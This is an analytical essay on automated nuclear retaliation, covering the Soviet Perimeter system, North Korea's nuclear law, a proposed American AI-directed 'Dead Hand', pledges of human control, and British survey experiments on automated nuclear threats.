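The Soviet Union faced the same danger of losing its leaders and relied more on machinery. In the exercise Blair describes, on 13 November 1984, the Soviet General Staff sent a radio station near Moscow a message containing part of the codes that unlock nuclear missiles. The station passed a launch order to a communications rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket relayed the order in flight to a long-range missile, which left its silo and flew to a test area in Kamchatka. American intelligence saw two launches 40 minutes apart.

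In a war, the rockets would fly over the missile fields and transmit the order directly to the silos. Blair wrote that crews in the field might have no part in the launch. A small team at the radio station would carry out "certain mechanical procedures" and machines would do the rest.

Perimeter checked for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and for contact with the leadership. According to the 2001 chapter, the supreme commander also had to have authorised this kind of retaliation in advance. A command centre could then launch with its own codes. Blair noted that American commanders had authority under similar conditions, with less technical equipment and more people able to order a launch.

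Whether Perimeter could ever have launched without a human decision is still disputed, and some of the conflicting testimony comes from the same set of interviews. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) records a conversation in December 1992 with General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces. He said that a system called the Dead Hand was in place and would launch all the remaining missiles even if every leader and command centre were gone. Light, radioactivity and overpressure would trigger it, and nobody would have to push a button. When the interviewer asked about earthquakes, Korobushin answered that the system was off and would be turned on only in a crisis.

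Nine months later, the missile engineer Viktor Surikov told the same project that he and his staff had designed the trigger, with seismic, light and radiation sensors. Two senior officials approved it, but Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, evidently while he was chief of the General Staff, then rejected it on the advice of Korobushin himself. Hines and colleagues recorded Surikov as saying that nobody ever built the mechanism.

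Surikov's account fits the other evidence better. The 2001 chapter describes an original plan in which Perimeter, once active, would launch unless it received an order to stop within a certain time. The planners dropped this plan, partly because they might not have been able to stop a launch. Podvig concludes from Soviet documents that the system has never operated in the automatic mode, and that a launch would still have required somebody in the chain of command to assess the situation. Korobushin may have been describing the last stage, in which silo missiles could fire without their crews. If so, he and Surikov disagreed less than it seems, because a person had to give the launch order but the system then sent it automatically.

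Podvig also mentions a proposal from the 1980s to switch on the automatic mode during a "threatening period" and tell the adversary about it. The proposal is very close to what Schelling's theory recommends, since it combines a binding rule with a public announcement, but the Soviet leadership didn't support it. One government's decision doesn't refute the theory, but the Soviets kept a person in the chain even though they had the technology and strongly feared an American first strike.

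Accounts differ on how many people would decide whether to launch. *Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019) describes three officers in a deep bunker, while Thompson (2009) describes a single soldier with a checklist, surrounded by evidence that the enemy has destroyed his country. When Thompson asked Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet officer who had written about the system, whether he would launch in that position, Yarynich replied, "I cannot say if I would push the button."

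The officer's doubt need not undermine deterrence. In the two-move game, with its illustrative payoffs, a 1 in 14 chance of launch is enough to deter the challenger, and an officer who would launch one time in five provides nearly three times that chance. Replacing him with a machine would add little deterrence against an ordinary challenger, and would remove the last person who might notice that the sensors were wrong.

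Moscow kept quiet about the system partly out of habit and partly because the Soviets worried that the Americans would find a way to disable it. Thompson thought a third reason was more interesting. In a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009), he wrote that the Soviets also built it "to deter themselves". Leaders who trust that retaliation will follow even if they die have less reason to launch on an uncertain warning.

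A simple example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose a leader thinks failing to answer a real attack would be as bad as starting a war by mistake. Without a backup, waiting means a real attack goes unanswered, so the leader should launch if the warning is more likely than not to be real. With a backup that has a 90% chance of retaliating anyway, the leader should launch only if at least 91% sure the warning is real. A backup meant to let the leader wait works even if the enemy has never heard of it, so Strangelove's objection doesn't apply.

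Perimeter still seems to be in service. The blog Russian Defense Policy quotes General Viktor Yesin, a former senior officer of the missile forces, as saying that it functions and that Russia has improved it. He added that by the time it went into action, Russia would have few missiles left to launch.

### North Korea's law and constitution

North Korea has published at least an outline of its arrangements. Under its 2022 law on nuclear forces, a nuclear strike will follow "automatically and immediately" if an enemy attack endangers the command system. In May 2026, many news reports presented this provision as a new clause of the country's constitution.

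The Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea's Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime's Strategic Posture* (2026) translates the new Article 89 of the country's constitution. It gives command of the nuclear forces to the chairman of the State Affairs Commission, Kim Jong Un, who "may also delegate authority to use nuclear forces to the state nuclear command organization". Article 89 neither contains the word "automatically" nor requires Kim to delegate anything.

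Analysts disagree on how much has changed. The Institute for the Study of War says this is the first time North Korea has mentioned delegating nuclear authority. *Quick Take* (2026), from the American website 38 North, says it is highly probable that the article only publicises existing plans, and traces delegated authority to the 2022 law. Both can be partly right, since a law can provide for an automatic strike without naming who will order it after Kim's death. The law's wording doesn't establish that a machine is involved, since Furtherance was also nearly automatic and consisted of orders to generals.

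Publication makes sense as deterrence. South Korea has plans to destroy the North's missile launchers and decision-making bodies in a war, and a strike that killed Kim might save Seoul if nobody else could order a launch. By the same illustrative threshold, a small chance that the command organisation would fire without him is enough to deter an attacker. Kim can create that much doubt without having delegated any launch authority.

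If he did delegate, the always/never dilemma would be unusually personal for him, because officers who could launch after his death might also be able to launch while he was alive, and a dictator has to fear his own generals as well as foreign missiles. The Institute for the Study of War says it isn't clear how willing he would be to hand over authority in practice. A lost radio link or a conventional strike on a headquarters could also look like the start of an attack on the leadership, so his enemies have reason to be careful what they hit.

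### The case for an American system

The best-known modern proposal for automating nuclear retaliation is *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, by two American defence experts, Lowther and McGiffin (2019). They start from the shrinking time available to respond to an attack. Soviet bombers needed hours to reach the United States. Land-based missiles cut that to about 30 minutes and submarine-launched missiles to about 15, and a hypersonic cruise missile might arrive six minutes after launch. Stealthy cruise missiles might not be detected until too late, and could strike the command system first. If an adversary believed that an American president couldn't detect an attack, decide and give orders in time, it might be tempted to attack.

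Under one proposal, the president would decide in advance how to respond to each kind of attack. An AI system would then detect the attack, choose among the approved options and direct the response. The proposal describes this as going further than Perimeter, because the system would act on its own assessment of the incoming threat.

At its strongest, their argument is that the president's judgement would still govern the response. A plan made over months with expert advice may well be better than one that a frightened person makes in six minutes. The alternatives they consider are also unattractive. The United States could build forces able to absorb a surprise attack and then retaliate, but that means accepting many deaths and redesigning a modernisation programme that would already cost $494 billion over ten years. It could strike first when intelligence warned of an attack. Or it could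 put missiles close to its rivals, so that they too had only minutes to decide and might agree to arms control.

Wargames in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* suggest that weaknesses in a nuclear command system encourage predelegation or automation. The paper considers this less dangerous than the overconfidence that comes from being able to hack the other side's system.

Several of the replies concern the machine. Horowitz told Field that designers would have to train a warning algorithm entirely on simulated data, because no country has ever launched a nuclear missile attack on another. He also feared that "the Petrov of the future" would trust the machine or wouldn't be there at all. Field recalls a study in which pilots said they would never act on an automated engine-fire warning without other evidence. In the simulator they acted on the warning alone, then remembered corroborating evidence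 that hadn't existed. Lowther and McGiffin concede part of this, calling AI "no panacea" and noting that a system can't learn nuclear war by playing it repeatedly, the way a computer learned Go.

Horowitz also replies that a country whose forces can survive a first strike doesn't need to respond within minutes. This seems to me the decisive reply if the aim is deterrence.

American submarines at sea could still retaliate hours after an attack. Lowther and McGiffin object that by the time of a second strike, the first strike has already landed. But launching sooner wouldn't stop the missiles already in flight. It would mainly save American land-based missiles that the attack might otherwise destroy, and perhaps hit some enemy weapons that hadn't yet been launched.

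In exchange, the United States would rely on warnings instead of confirmed explosions, and warnings are often false. On 13 January 1978, the commander of a Soviet radar unit ran training data on the live computer to impress a visiting party official. The data showed a missile attack from China, and the alarm reached the General Staff. According to Podvig, an army command centre cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the supposed impact. Soviet procedure normally waited for nuclear explosions before a launch order, so there was time to find the mistake. An American system would have better sensors and could compare readings from several of them, but if it were designed to respond before a missile landed six minutes after launch, it would have to act on much less evidence.

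Furtherance also weakens the claim that decisions made calmly in advance will be good ones. Its planners had years to think and still produced orders that could have destroyed China for something the Soviet Union had done. An officer might have balked at those orders, as most of the Soviet command centres did at the mistaken alert, but a machine would have carried them out.

In *Whither Skynet?*, O'Brien (2019) argued that an American Dead Hand should remain "a dead issue". Lowther and McGiffin themselves wrote that their main concern was shrinking decision time, whether or not the United States chose AI to address it.

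### Pledges of human control

Four of the nine nuclear-armed states have made the public pledges that Horowitz's 2026 article describes, and their wording differs.

| State | Position |
|---|---|
| United States, Britain, France | In a joint 2022 paper, promised human control of all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use |
| China | Agreed with the United States in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons |
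| Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel | Not parties to either statement |
| North Korea | Not a party to either statement; its 2022 law promises an automatic strike if an attack endangers its command system |

The 2022 promise is broader than the Chinese-American wording because it covers the information that reaches a leader as well as the leader's decision. Under the Chinese-American wording, a president could base the final decision on a machine's assessment that nobody had time to check. This difference matters as governments put more software into their warning and command systems. The Federation of American Scientists' *On the Precipice* (2026) examines AI as part of the current American effort to modernise nuclear command.

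Neither statement is a treaty or provides for inspections. They also don't rule out predelegation, because a general who orders a launch is human. Eisenhower's instructions would have been compatible with a promise of human control, and so would Perimeter with an officer in the bunker. Lowther and McGiffin's system would not, unless governments counted a decision the president made months before the attack as human control.

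## Automation compared with tripwire forces, audience costs and burned bridges

A government that keeps people in charge of its weapons has other ways to make a threat believable. It can station a tripwire force, which is too small to stop an attack but whose loss would draw the government into the war. It can make its threat in public, so that backing down would hurt its leader politically, an effect political scientists call audience costs. Or it can burn its bridges by removing its own line of retreat, as an army does when it destroys a bridge it has just crossed. The record of these older methods offers some guide to how automated threats might fare.

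### Tying hands and sinking costs

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways for a leader to show resolve. Tying hands means the leader will suffer for backing down if a rival challenges the threat, but loses nothing if no challenge comes. Sinking costs means spending money at once, for example by mobilising troops, which the leader can't recover whatever the rival does.

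The two-move deterrence game shows the difference. With the usual illustrative payoffs, an ordinary defender gets 3 if the challenger holds back, 1 by conceding and −10 by fighting. Suppose there are also resolute defenders, who care so much about the territory that they get −6 by conceding and −5 by fighting. The challenger can't tell the two kinds apart. A resolute defender can prove its resolve by spending a little over 2 on a conspicuous mobilisation, because an ordinary defender would gain only 2 by deterring the challenger and so wouldn't spend that much. Sinking costs therefore reveals resolve without creating it, but an ordinary defender can create resolve by tying its hands with a penalty for backing down. If the penalty is large enough, the challenger holds back and the defender never incurs it.

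A leader whose hands are tied ends up at war if a determined challenger attacks anyway. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, even though this makes war more likely.

Real signals usually both sink costs and tie hands. *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev 2005) notes that mobilisation costs money but also ties hands by improving the chance of winning. Leaders can then bluff, which they never do in Fearon's model. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) adds two more types. Installment costs fall due later whether or not anyone challenges the threat, like the upkeep of a foreign base. Reducible costs resemble a deposit that the state recovers if it keeps its word. In Quek's experiments, all four types made a threat more credible when the costs were high, but only reducible costs helped when they were low.

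Automation also combines tying hands with sinking costs. Building the system is a sunk cost, and running it is an installment cost. Quek counts the risk of a nuclear accident among the installment costs of keeping weapons abroad, and the risk of a false trigger is similar, since the owner bears it even if no rival ever issues a challenge. By Fearon's definition, a machine would be a pure way of tying hands only if it cost nothing and never misfired.

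### Defending a distant ally

Suppose a large state promises to defend a small ally across an ocean against the ally's stronger neighbour. The neighbour suspects that the large state would rather lose the ally than fight.

| | Tripwire force | Audience costs | Burned bridges | Automated response rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What forces the response** | Anger and damage to reputation after troops die | Punishment of a leader who backs down | Lack of any way to retreat | The machine's instructions |
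| **Who makes the last choice** | The leadership | The leadership | Commanders, who can fight or surrender | Nobody, unless there is an override |
| **How visible it is** | Very: a rival can count troops | The threat is public, but the penalty is a guess | Usually very | Hardly: a rival can't see the software |
| **Whether the state can undo it** | Yes, by withdrawing the troops before an attack | Partly, with loopholes or excuses | Slowly or not at all | Only with an override |
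| **How it fails** | The state accepts the loss, or help comes too late | The public prefers peace | The trapped force surrenders | It misfires, or the rival doesn't believe in it |

If the large state relies on a garrison, the neighbour's attack kills some of the garrison's soldiers, and the large state's leaders must then decide whether to send the main army. With the illustrative payoffs, they fight only if the penalty for ignoring the deaths exceeds 11. A public promise works in the same way, except that the penalty comes from voters or other allies. The state could also send an army with no ships to bring it home. The leaders would then have to fight or lose the army, but its commanders could still surrender. Two devices that are too weak separately may be enough together. For example, a penalty of 6 for ignoring the deaths and another 6 for breaking the promise would total 12, enough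 to make the leaders fight.

An automated rule needs no such penalty, and the leaders can't decide after an attack that it was only a border skirmish. But the neighbour has much better evidence of the garrison than of the machine.

Replacing a tripwire garrison with robots would combine the disadvantages of tripwire forces and automation. Lindsay (2024) writes in *The More Dismal Science* that automated forces "literally have no skin in the game". A rival can't tell whether the owner chose them because they fight well or because the owner is unwilling to suffer losses. This objection is weaker against a machine that makes the decision, provided the war it could start would endanger its owner's people.

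### Do tripwires work?

Schelling's example of a tripwire was West Berlin, where 7,000 American soldiers served in an Allied garrison of 12,000. "Bluntly, they can die," he wrote, and he thought the fighting couldn't stop with their deaths. *The Truth About Tripwires* (Reiter and Poast, 2021) gives two reasons to doubt this.

Soldiers' deaths don't always lead to demands for war. The United States eventually withdrew its peacekeepers after losing troops in Beirut in 1983 and in Mogadishu in 1993. In 1941, attacks on two American destroyers killed 126 men, but President Franklin Roosevelt ordered no retaliation. Naval recruitment fell by 15%.

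Survey results are mixed. Michael Tomz found that Americans disapproved more of a president who made a threat and then did nothing if 20 Americans had already died. Ward and Musgrave, in *How do we know if U.S. troops in South Korea are a viable tripwire?*, studied whether Americans were more willing to defend a country under attack if U.S. troops were there. According to the version on Hot Air (2018), a force of a few thousand raised support by about 3 percentage points, and an alliance treaty by about 5. Expectations about casualties and the chance of success mattered far more, making a difference of roughly 15 points in one comparison. Ward and Musgrave acknowledge that deaths might have a stronger effect than the presence of troops alone. *Testing Tripwire Theory Using Survey Experiments*, a 2021 preprint, calls the idea that attacks on American troops would rally the public behind escalation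 "largely untested".

Reiter and Poast's second reason is that an attacker may expect to win before help arrives. In March 1949, when the North Korean leader Kim Il Sung asked Stalin to support an invasion of the South, Stalin first asked how many Americans were there. Kim said there might be 20,000, and Stalin declined. By September, North Korea estimated that there were between 500 and 2,400. Stalin approved the invasion in April 1950, insisting that it be quick. The United States did intervene, so the tripwire failed to deter the attack even though the Americans were willing to fight.

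Between the two decisions, the Soviet Union also tested its first nuclear weapon, and the Communists won in China. Reiter and Poast don't claim that the troop withdrawal was enough to cause the invasion, but the records show that Stalin cared about both the number of American troops and the speed of victory.

Their third case, Germany's invasion of Belgium in 1914, is more relevant to automation. Helmuth von Moltke, the German chief of staff, assumed that Britain would enter the war but invaded anyway because he expected the British army to arrive too late. A machine that guaranteed Britain would send the same army on the same timetable would not have deterred him. Automation can make a response more certain, but that deters a quick conquest only if the response is fast enough to stop the attack or harmful enough to outweigh its gains.

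West Berlin is weaker evidence for tripwires than Schelling thought. Soviet and East German records contain no plan to invade, so there may have been no attack for the garrison to deter. But the garrison may also have deterred so well that no one planned an invasion.

Other work is more favourable to stationing troops abroad. *Being There* (Gartzke and Kagotani 2017) uses data since the Second World War and finds that deterrence is stronger when more of America's military capability is on an ally's territory, and weaker when more of it is only nearby. That capability includes forces large enough to fight, so the finding doesn't show that a small garrison would be enough to deter an attack. *Conventional Tripwire Deterrence* (2018), a University of Chicago dissertation, predicts that a small force can tie a defender's hands through nationalism.

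### Do leaders pay for empty threats?

In 1994 Fearon argued that democracies have an advantage in crises because their leaders would pay a high political price for backing down from a public threat. Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, looked for evidence in crises since 1945 and found hardly any. They give four reasons:

- Leaders think it unwise to commit themselves without a way out.
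- The public cares more about whether a policy is good than about whether it matches what the leader said.
- People care about national honour whether or not their leader has made a threat.
- Authoritarian rivals don't reason about democratic politics in the way the theory assumes.

Snyder and Borghard cite a 1977 study of twentieth-century crises by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, who found no case in which a threat created a commitment that the state didn't already have. Governments more often warned of unspecified "grave consequences", which let them learn how determined the rival was before deciding what to do. A machine can't carry out a threat of unspecified consequences, so somebody has to define the trigger and the response. Even if the government keeps these details secret, it has given up some of the room for interpretation that leaders value.

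Defenders of audience cost theory reply that the penalty for bluffing may be effective but hard to observe, because leaders who would suffer it avoid bluffing. Snyder and Borghard accept that this happens, but note that leaders sometimes abandon threats. They list the 1956 Suez crisis as a case in which a democratic government backed down and its public did not punish it. They found no case in which a public that opposed using force punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat.

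Experiments support the theory more strongly, though a survey may draw more attention to a broken promise than ordinary news does. Tomz found substantial audience costs even after accounting for people's policy views. Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz found that these costs are far smaller when a president can justify backing down by citing new information. A leader who overrode an automated system could offer the same excuse, but a system with no override would attack anyway.

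The historical evidence on audience costs is mixed. Albert Wolf, a political scientist, argues that they helped bring down the Israeli prime minister Ehud Olmert after he failed to carry out his threats in the 2006 Lebanon war. But Wolf notes that the American public largely approved when President Obama did not enforce his "red line" over Syria's chemical weapons.

A machine has one advantage over audience costs because a foreign ruler can take it seriously without understanding how voters in another country would react. He only has to believe that the machine exists and that nobody will stop it.

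### Reiter's case that states keep their hands free

Dan Reiter, who wrote the tripwire article with Paul Poast, has since extended the argument to every device of this kind. In *Untied Hands* (2025), he argues that states avoid binding themselves because they fear being dragged into the wrong war. The book's introduction, *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, covers five devices: brinkmanship, alliance commitments, tripwires, leaders who are or pretend to be mad, and automation. According to Reiter, leaders who want to strengthen a threat usually sink costs, because this leaves them free to back out, whereas Fearon's model had implied that they should generally prefer to tie their hands.

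Much of Reiter's evidence comes from the Cold War:

- Every alliance treaty since 1945 contains language that lets a member stay out of a war without clearly breaking the treaty.
- Presidents Truman, Eisenhower and Kennedy did not send small forces to Europe in order to tie their own hands.
- In two data sets of coercion attempts involving nuclear-armed states, brinkmanship never clearly succeeded. The Cuban missile crisis is a partial exception.

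Reiter allows for exceptions, such as President Lyndon Johnson's belief in 1964 that an alliance bound the United States to defend South Vietnam. When states do tie their hands, they do so as loosely as they can. Reiter also doesn't claim that these devices can't work. States avoid some of them because they would work, leaving no escape from an unwanted war.

The chapter *Leaders without Reason and Machines without Souls* concludes that no state has given a computer the power to go to war, and that Perimeter is no exception. In a July 2025 post about the book, Reiter also predicted that states "will not hand over decisions to start wars to computers". He pointed to recent crises in which governments controlled escalation. Iran, for example, attacked an American base it knew had missile defences and avoided more dangerous attacks on American warships.

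Reiter's historical claim is much better supported than his prediction. Few governments have had both nuclear weapons and the technology to automate them, and that technology has been crude for most of its history. Recent crises are evidence that leaders value control, but not of what a leader would do when close to defeat. Reiter's distinction between apparent and actual hand-tying also makes his thesis harder to test. North Korea's law promising an automatic strike, for example, could be a real commitment or a claim by a leader who has kept every choice for himself.

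### Aversion or lack of need

In *Delegating Destruction* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz agree with Reiter that giving a computer control is an extreme way of tying hands, but they think states have an incentive to do it. They argue that the older devices still leave a person to decide whether to launch, and their survey experiments suggest that automation can strengthen a nuclear threat. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), they say most leaders are unlikely to automate nuclear use. Besides the fears of a first strike and a rapid defeat that Horowitz had already described, they think losing a conventional war could tempt a state to do so.

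The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether a desperate government would overcome its reluctance. No government has done so, but that doesn't settle the question, because even a leader who didn't particularly fear machines might have no use for one.

Suppose the distant ally's neighbour correctly believes there is a 10% chance that the garrison's deaths would lead to war. With the illustrative payoffs, that is already enough to deter an ordinary challenger, so a machine that responds 95% of the time adds no deterrence against one. If a determined challenger attacks anyway, the machine makes war nearly certain, so the defender has reason to reject it out of self-interest alone.

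If war is worth −100 to each side instead of −10, a chance of response of only about 1% is enough to deter a challenger. The same change makes a firm commitment more dangerous for the defender. Nuclear weapons therefore make tying one's hands both less necessary and more dangerous, so nuclear history is poor evidence for separating the two explanations.

The best evidence would come from states whose threats would fail without automation. For example, other states may not believe that a leader would risk nuclear war to keep newly conquered territory, and automation would add the most to a threat of that kind. If leaders in that position had reliable technology and a way to prove its use, but still refused to adopt it, this would support Reiter. If they adopted it, it would seem more likely that leaders had held back earlier because they didn't need it.

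The reasons governments give in private would also help. Soviet planners worried that they couldn't stop an automatic Perimeter, which suggests aversion. But with an officer in the bunker, they also had little need for a fully automatic system.

Improvements in machine reliability could show why leaders are reluctant to automate. Leaders who mainly fear false triggers should become more willing as reliability improves, while those who fear losing the choice itself won't want even a perfect machine. Reiter's argument also implies that leaders should be more willing to bind themselves when the wrong war would do less harm. Reiter notes that militaries are beginning to deploy autonomous weapons, but they may want these weapons for speed or to save soldiers' lives, so the deployments are little evidence of whether they want to give up the power to back down.

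Public pledges of human control are weaker evidence that a government fears automated launch systems, because a government that has no use for such a system can sign a pledge as easily. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* notes that no agreed definitions or accountability mechanisms exist for putting the principle into practice.

Public claims to have automated are also unreliable because, as Schwartz and Horowitz note, a state may be bluffing. A leader who wanted the bargaining advantage but shared the aversion that Reiter describes would claim to have automated without doing so.

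## Survey experiments on automated nuclear threats

No nuclear crisis has yet depended on whether a government had automated its threat. The closest substitute for a real case is to describe such a threat to people in a country it targets and ask what they would do. Schwartz and Horowitz ran three such experiments for *Delegating Destruction*, two with the British public and one with Members of Parliament (MPs). The public found a nuclear threat more believable when a computer would carry it out. MPs did not find the automated threat more believable, but they were still less willing to defy it.

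### A Russian invasion of Estonia

The scenario is set in 2030. The war in Ukraine ended in 2025, Vladimir Putin still leads Russia, and Russian forces have invaded Estonia, a NATO member that Britain has promised to help defend. Putin publicly threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his troops in Estonia. In *Out of the Loop*, an earlier version of the paper, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) explain that they avoided a threat of massive attack because people might not believe it.

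In one version of the threat, Putin would make the final decision himself. In the other, a computer would make the final decision, and Russia's AI systems would launch automatically if its early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or a deployment of strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies confirm that Putin has given the order, and in the automated version they also confirm that the system is on.

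Participants estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, and the chance that it would use one by mistake if NATO did not. They also said how strongly they would support Britain helping to cross the line. The table shows how answers about the automated threat differed from answers about the threat under Putin's control.

| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
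| **Participants** | 800 UK adults, September 2023 | About 1,060 UK adults, February 2024 | 117 MPs, October 2024 |
| **Threats each person compared** | One of the two | One of the two | Both, in random order |
| **Chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line** | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No clear difference (39.1% against 38.5%) |
| **Support for crossing the line** | Lower | Lower, but not significantly | About 9 points lower |
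| **Chance of accidental use** | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No clear difference (28.2% against 26.3%) |

### What the British public thought

In Study 1, 20% of participants who read about the automated threat strongly opposed crossing Putin's line, compared with 10.9% of those who read about the other threat. Between 42% and 47% still supported crossing it. Schwartz and Horowitz attribute this support to Britain's treaty commitment and to some participants' suspicion that Russia was bluffing.

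Schwartz and Horowitz estimated in the earlier version that greater credibility explained just over a quarter of automation's effect on willingness. Such estimates depend on strong assumptions, but this one suggests that automation influenced people mostly in some other way.

For Study 2, Schwartz and Horowitz removed the sentences about who would make the final decision, because a real system might well have an override. People still found the automated threat more credible, but the difference in their willingness to defy it was no longer statistically significant. Commitment theory predicts something like this, since a rival who can hope for an override has less reason to yield. But the loss of significance could also be due to chance, so the two studies don't establish that the change in wording caused it.

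Schwartz and Horowitz had also expected the automated threat to make people more afraid of Russia, keener on military spending and less keen on nuclear disarmament. It did none of these to a significant degree. They think this is because a nuclear threat of any kind pushed opinion nearly as far as it would go.

The public's fear of accidents is a problem for the theory, in which deterrence depends on the gap between the chance of a strike after defiance and the chance after compliance. In Study 1, automation raised both chances by about the same amount, so the gap hardly changed, yet people became less willing to cross the line. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that fear of an accident may itself encourage a target to back down. That makes sense if backing down ends the crisis and Russia then turns the system off, but much less sense if the system stays on.

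### What the MPs thought

The 117 MPs read the milder wording from Study 2. They matched the House of Commons reasonably well by party. About 67% were Labour, compared with 61% of all MPs.

The 9-point drop in support for crossing the line amounts to about ten people. If automation made no difference, a drop that large would occur by chance about 2% of the time. But Schwartz and Horowitz tested three outcomes, and a strict correction for multiple tests would require that probability to be below about 1.7%. The result is suggestive, and a second sample of MPs could easily weaken it.

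The size of automation's effect also depends on how support is measured. The earlier version of the paper includes a third threat, in which Putin warns NATO not to attack but doesn't mention nuclear weapons. Moving from this vague warning to an automated nuclear threat shifted MPs' support by 0.56 points on a seven-point scale, and automation accounted for 0.18 of that, or about a third. The effect looks larger when Schwartz and Horowitz count only whether an MP supported crossing the line. On that measure the total shift was 13.3 percentage points, and automation accounted for about 9 of them, or about two thirds.

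The sample of MPs was small, but that probably doesn't explain why the study found no effect on credibility. The same MPs rated nuclear use significantly more likely, by about 4 points, after an explicit threat than after the vague warning, so a 12-point effect like the one in Study 1 would probably have shown up too. The milder wording doesn't explain the missing effect either, because the public in Study 2 read the same wording and still found the automated threat more credible.

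This gap between politicians and voters is unusual. The earlier version cites political scientist Joshua Kertzer's review of 162 experiments run on both elites and the public. In almost 90% of them, the effects on the two groups didn't differ in size. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may understand nuclear deterrence better than the public does, but add that the average MP is far from a nuclear expert.

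The 38.5% that MPs gave for the threat under Putin's own control may be the most important number for a leader deciding whether to automate. With the base crisis game's illustrative payoffs, a state should yield once the risk of disaster passes 21%. By that standard, Putin's threat was credible enough without a machine. This is equally consistent with the suggestion that leaders haven't automated because they don't need to and with Reiter's view that they are averse to binding themselves.

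The MPs didn't behave as those payoffs imply, however. If the scale ran from 1 to 7, as is usual, the average MP leaned towards crossing the line after either threat. Crossing at a 39% risk is worthwhile in the base game only if the loss from disaster is less than about 3.7, instead of 10. Perhaps MPs valued Estonia and the alliance more than the illustrative payoffs allow, thought that a threat of "at least one" weapon meant something well short of total war, or didn't mean the percentages literally. They also put the chance of an accidental Russian nuclear strike at over a quarter even if NATO complied, which would make backing down terrifying too.

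### Why MPs might back down from a threat they find no more credible

Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations. The first is that MPs were less sure of their estimate for the automated threat, because the technology is new and nobody can bargain with a computer as they could with Putin. They compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that it is safer to believe in God because the loss from wrongly disbelieving could be infinite. Similarly, the loss from backing down is limited, whereas the loss from a nuclear war might not be.

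Pascal's argument doesn't explain the difference between the two threats. A 39% chance of a nuclear strike is just as good a reason for caution if Putin makes the decision. Uncertainty about the odds doesn't lower the expected payoff from standing firm either. With the illustrative payoffs, a state certain that the risk is 39% expects −1.46 from standing firm, as does a state that thinks the risk is equally likely to be 9% or 69%.

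The explanation works only if MPs dislike unknown odds for their own sake. Many people do, as Daniel Ellsberg argued in 1961. There is also some evidence that professionals hesitate in this way when facing AI. According to Virginia Commonwealth University's Wilder School, Christopher Whyte put emergency managers and national security professionals through simulated attacks. They were more hesitant, and doubted their own abilities more, when the threat was entirely AI-driven than when it came from human hackers, with or without AI assistance. But those threats were not nuclear, and someone who hesitates during an attack may be slow to concede as well as slow to fight back.

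Schwartz and Horowitz asked each MP for a single percentage, so they couldn't tell a confident 39% from a guess. A follow-up could ask for a range. If uncertainty makes MPs back down, the ones who do should be those whose ranges widen most under automation.

Their second explanation is political. An MP who abandons Estonia has to defend that decision to voters, and an unprecedented machine may be a better excuse than another threat from Putin. Yielding would then be less damaging, as in Johnson's suggestion about dangers outside both sides' control, so a smaller risk would be enough to make the MP yield.

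Politicians seem to consider voters' views even on nuclear questions. *Atomic Responsiveness*, an experiment on UK parliamentarians and American and British officials, varied the level of public support for nuclear strikes. High public support made participants more willing to endorse using nuclear weapons first against a country without them. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025) reports that high public support also made other countries' nuclear threats look more credible.

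This establishes that the motive exists, but voters also have to accept the excuse. The best available evidence on that is Study 2, in which members of the public read the same wording as the MPs, and automation did not significantly reduce their willingness to fight. Voters might still forgive a retreat they wouldn't have chosen, but the studies didn't test this. Researchers could test it directly by telling participants that the government had backed down, telling half of them that the threat had been automated, and asking them all whether they approved of the retreat.

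Fear of accidents can't explain the MPs' answers, because they saw no significant difference in that risk. They probably weren't trying to please the researchers either. They had seen both threats and could probably guess what the experiment was about, but an MP who wanted to give the expected answer would have rated the automated threat as more credible too. Chance remains a serious possibility because about ten people account for the whole effect.

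### What participants had to take as given

The intelligence agencies' confirmation removes the hardest part of making an automated threat, which is convincing a rival that a machine it can't inspect is real. In a real crisis, the agencies might disagree, or report only that Putin had made a speech. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that people react in proportion to how likely they think the system is to exist. The 12.3-point effect in Study 1 would then shrink to about 6 points if they thought the chance was 50%, and to about 1 point if they thought it was 10%.

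The two versions of the threat also differ in more than who decides. The automated version mentions AI, which may remind respondents of films about machines that start wars. Its trigger is arguably wider, since it includes deploying strike aircraft, whereas the other version refers to using them. A version in which Putin had given irrevocable orders to a general, or one with a simple mechanical trigger, would help separate the effect of losing human control from the effect of the word "AI".

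Every participant was British. Britain has its own nuclear weapons and leads the NATO force stationed in Estonia, so its citizens might be harder to frighten than most. But Russia has a history of semi-automated launch systems and accepted enormous losses in Ukraine, which might make its threats easier to believe. Overall, Schwartz and Horowitz consider the scenario neither too easy nor too hard a test. The experiment can't show how Americans would react, which matters because an American president would have a large say in NATO's response. It also can't show how anyone would react to the same threat from North Korea.

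Participants also risked nothing by answering. In a real crisis, most MPs would not take part in the decision, and the ministers who did would have days of briefings, pressure from allies and a chance to talk to Moscow. A survey measures first reactions, before anyone has looked for a way around the automated system.

The earlier version of the paper has some evidence on one way to avoid the stated trigger, helping Estonia without missiles or strike aircraft. Explicit nuclear threats reduced public support for that too, so people apparently didn't treat the trigger as a precise limit up to which NATO could safely go. Military planners might treat it that way, since they would study it closely.

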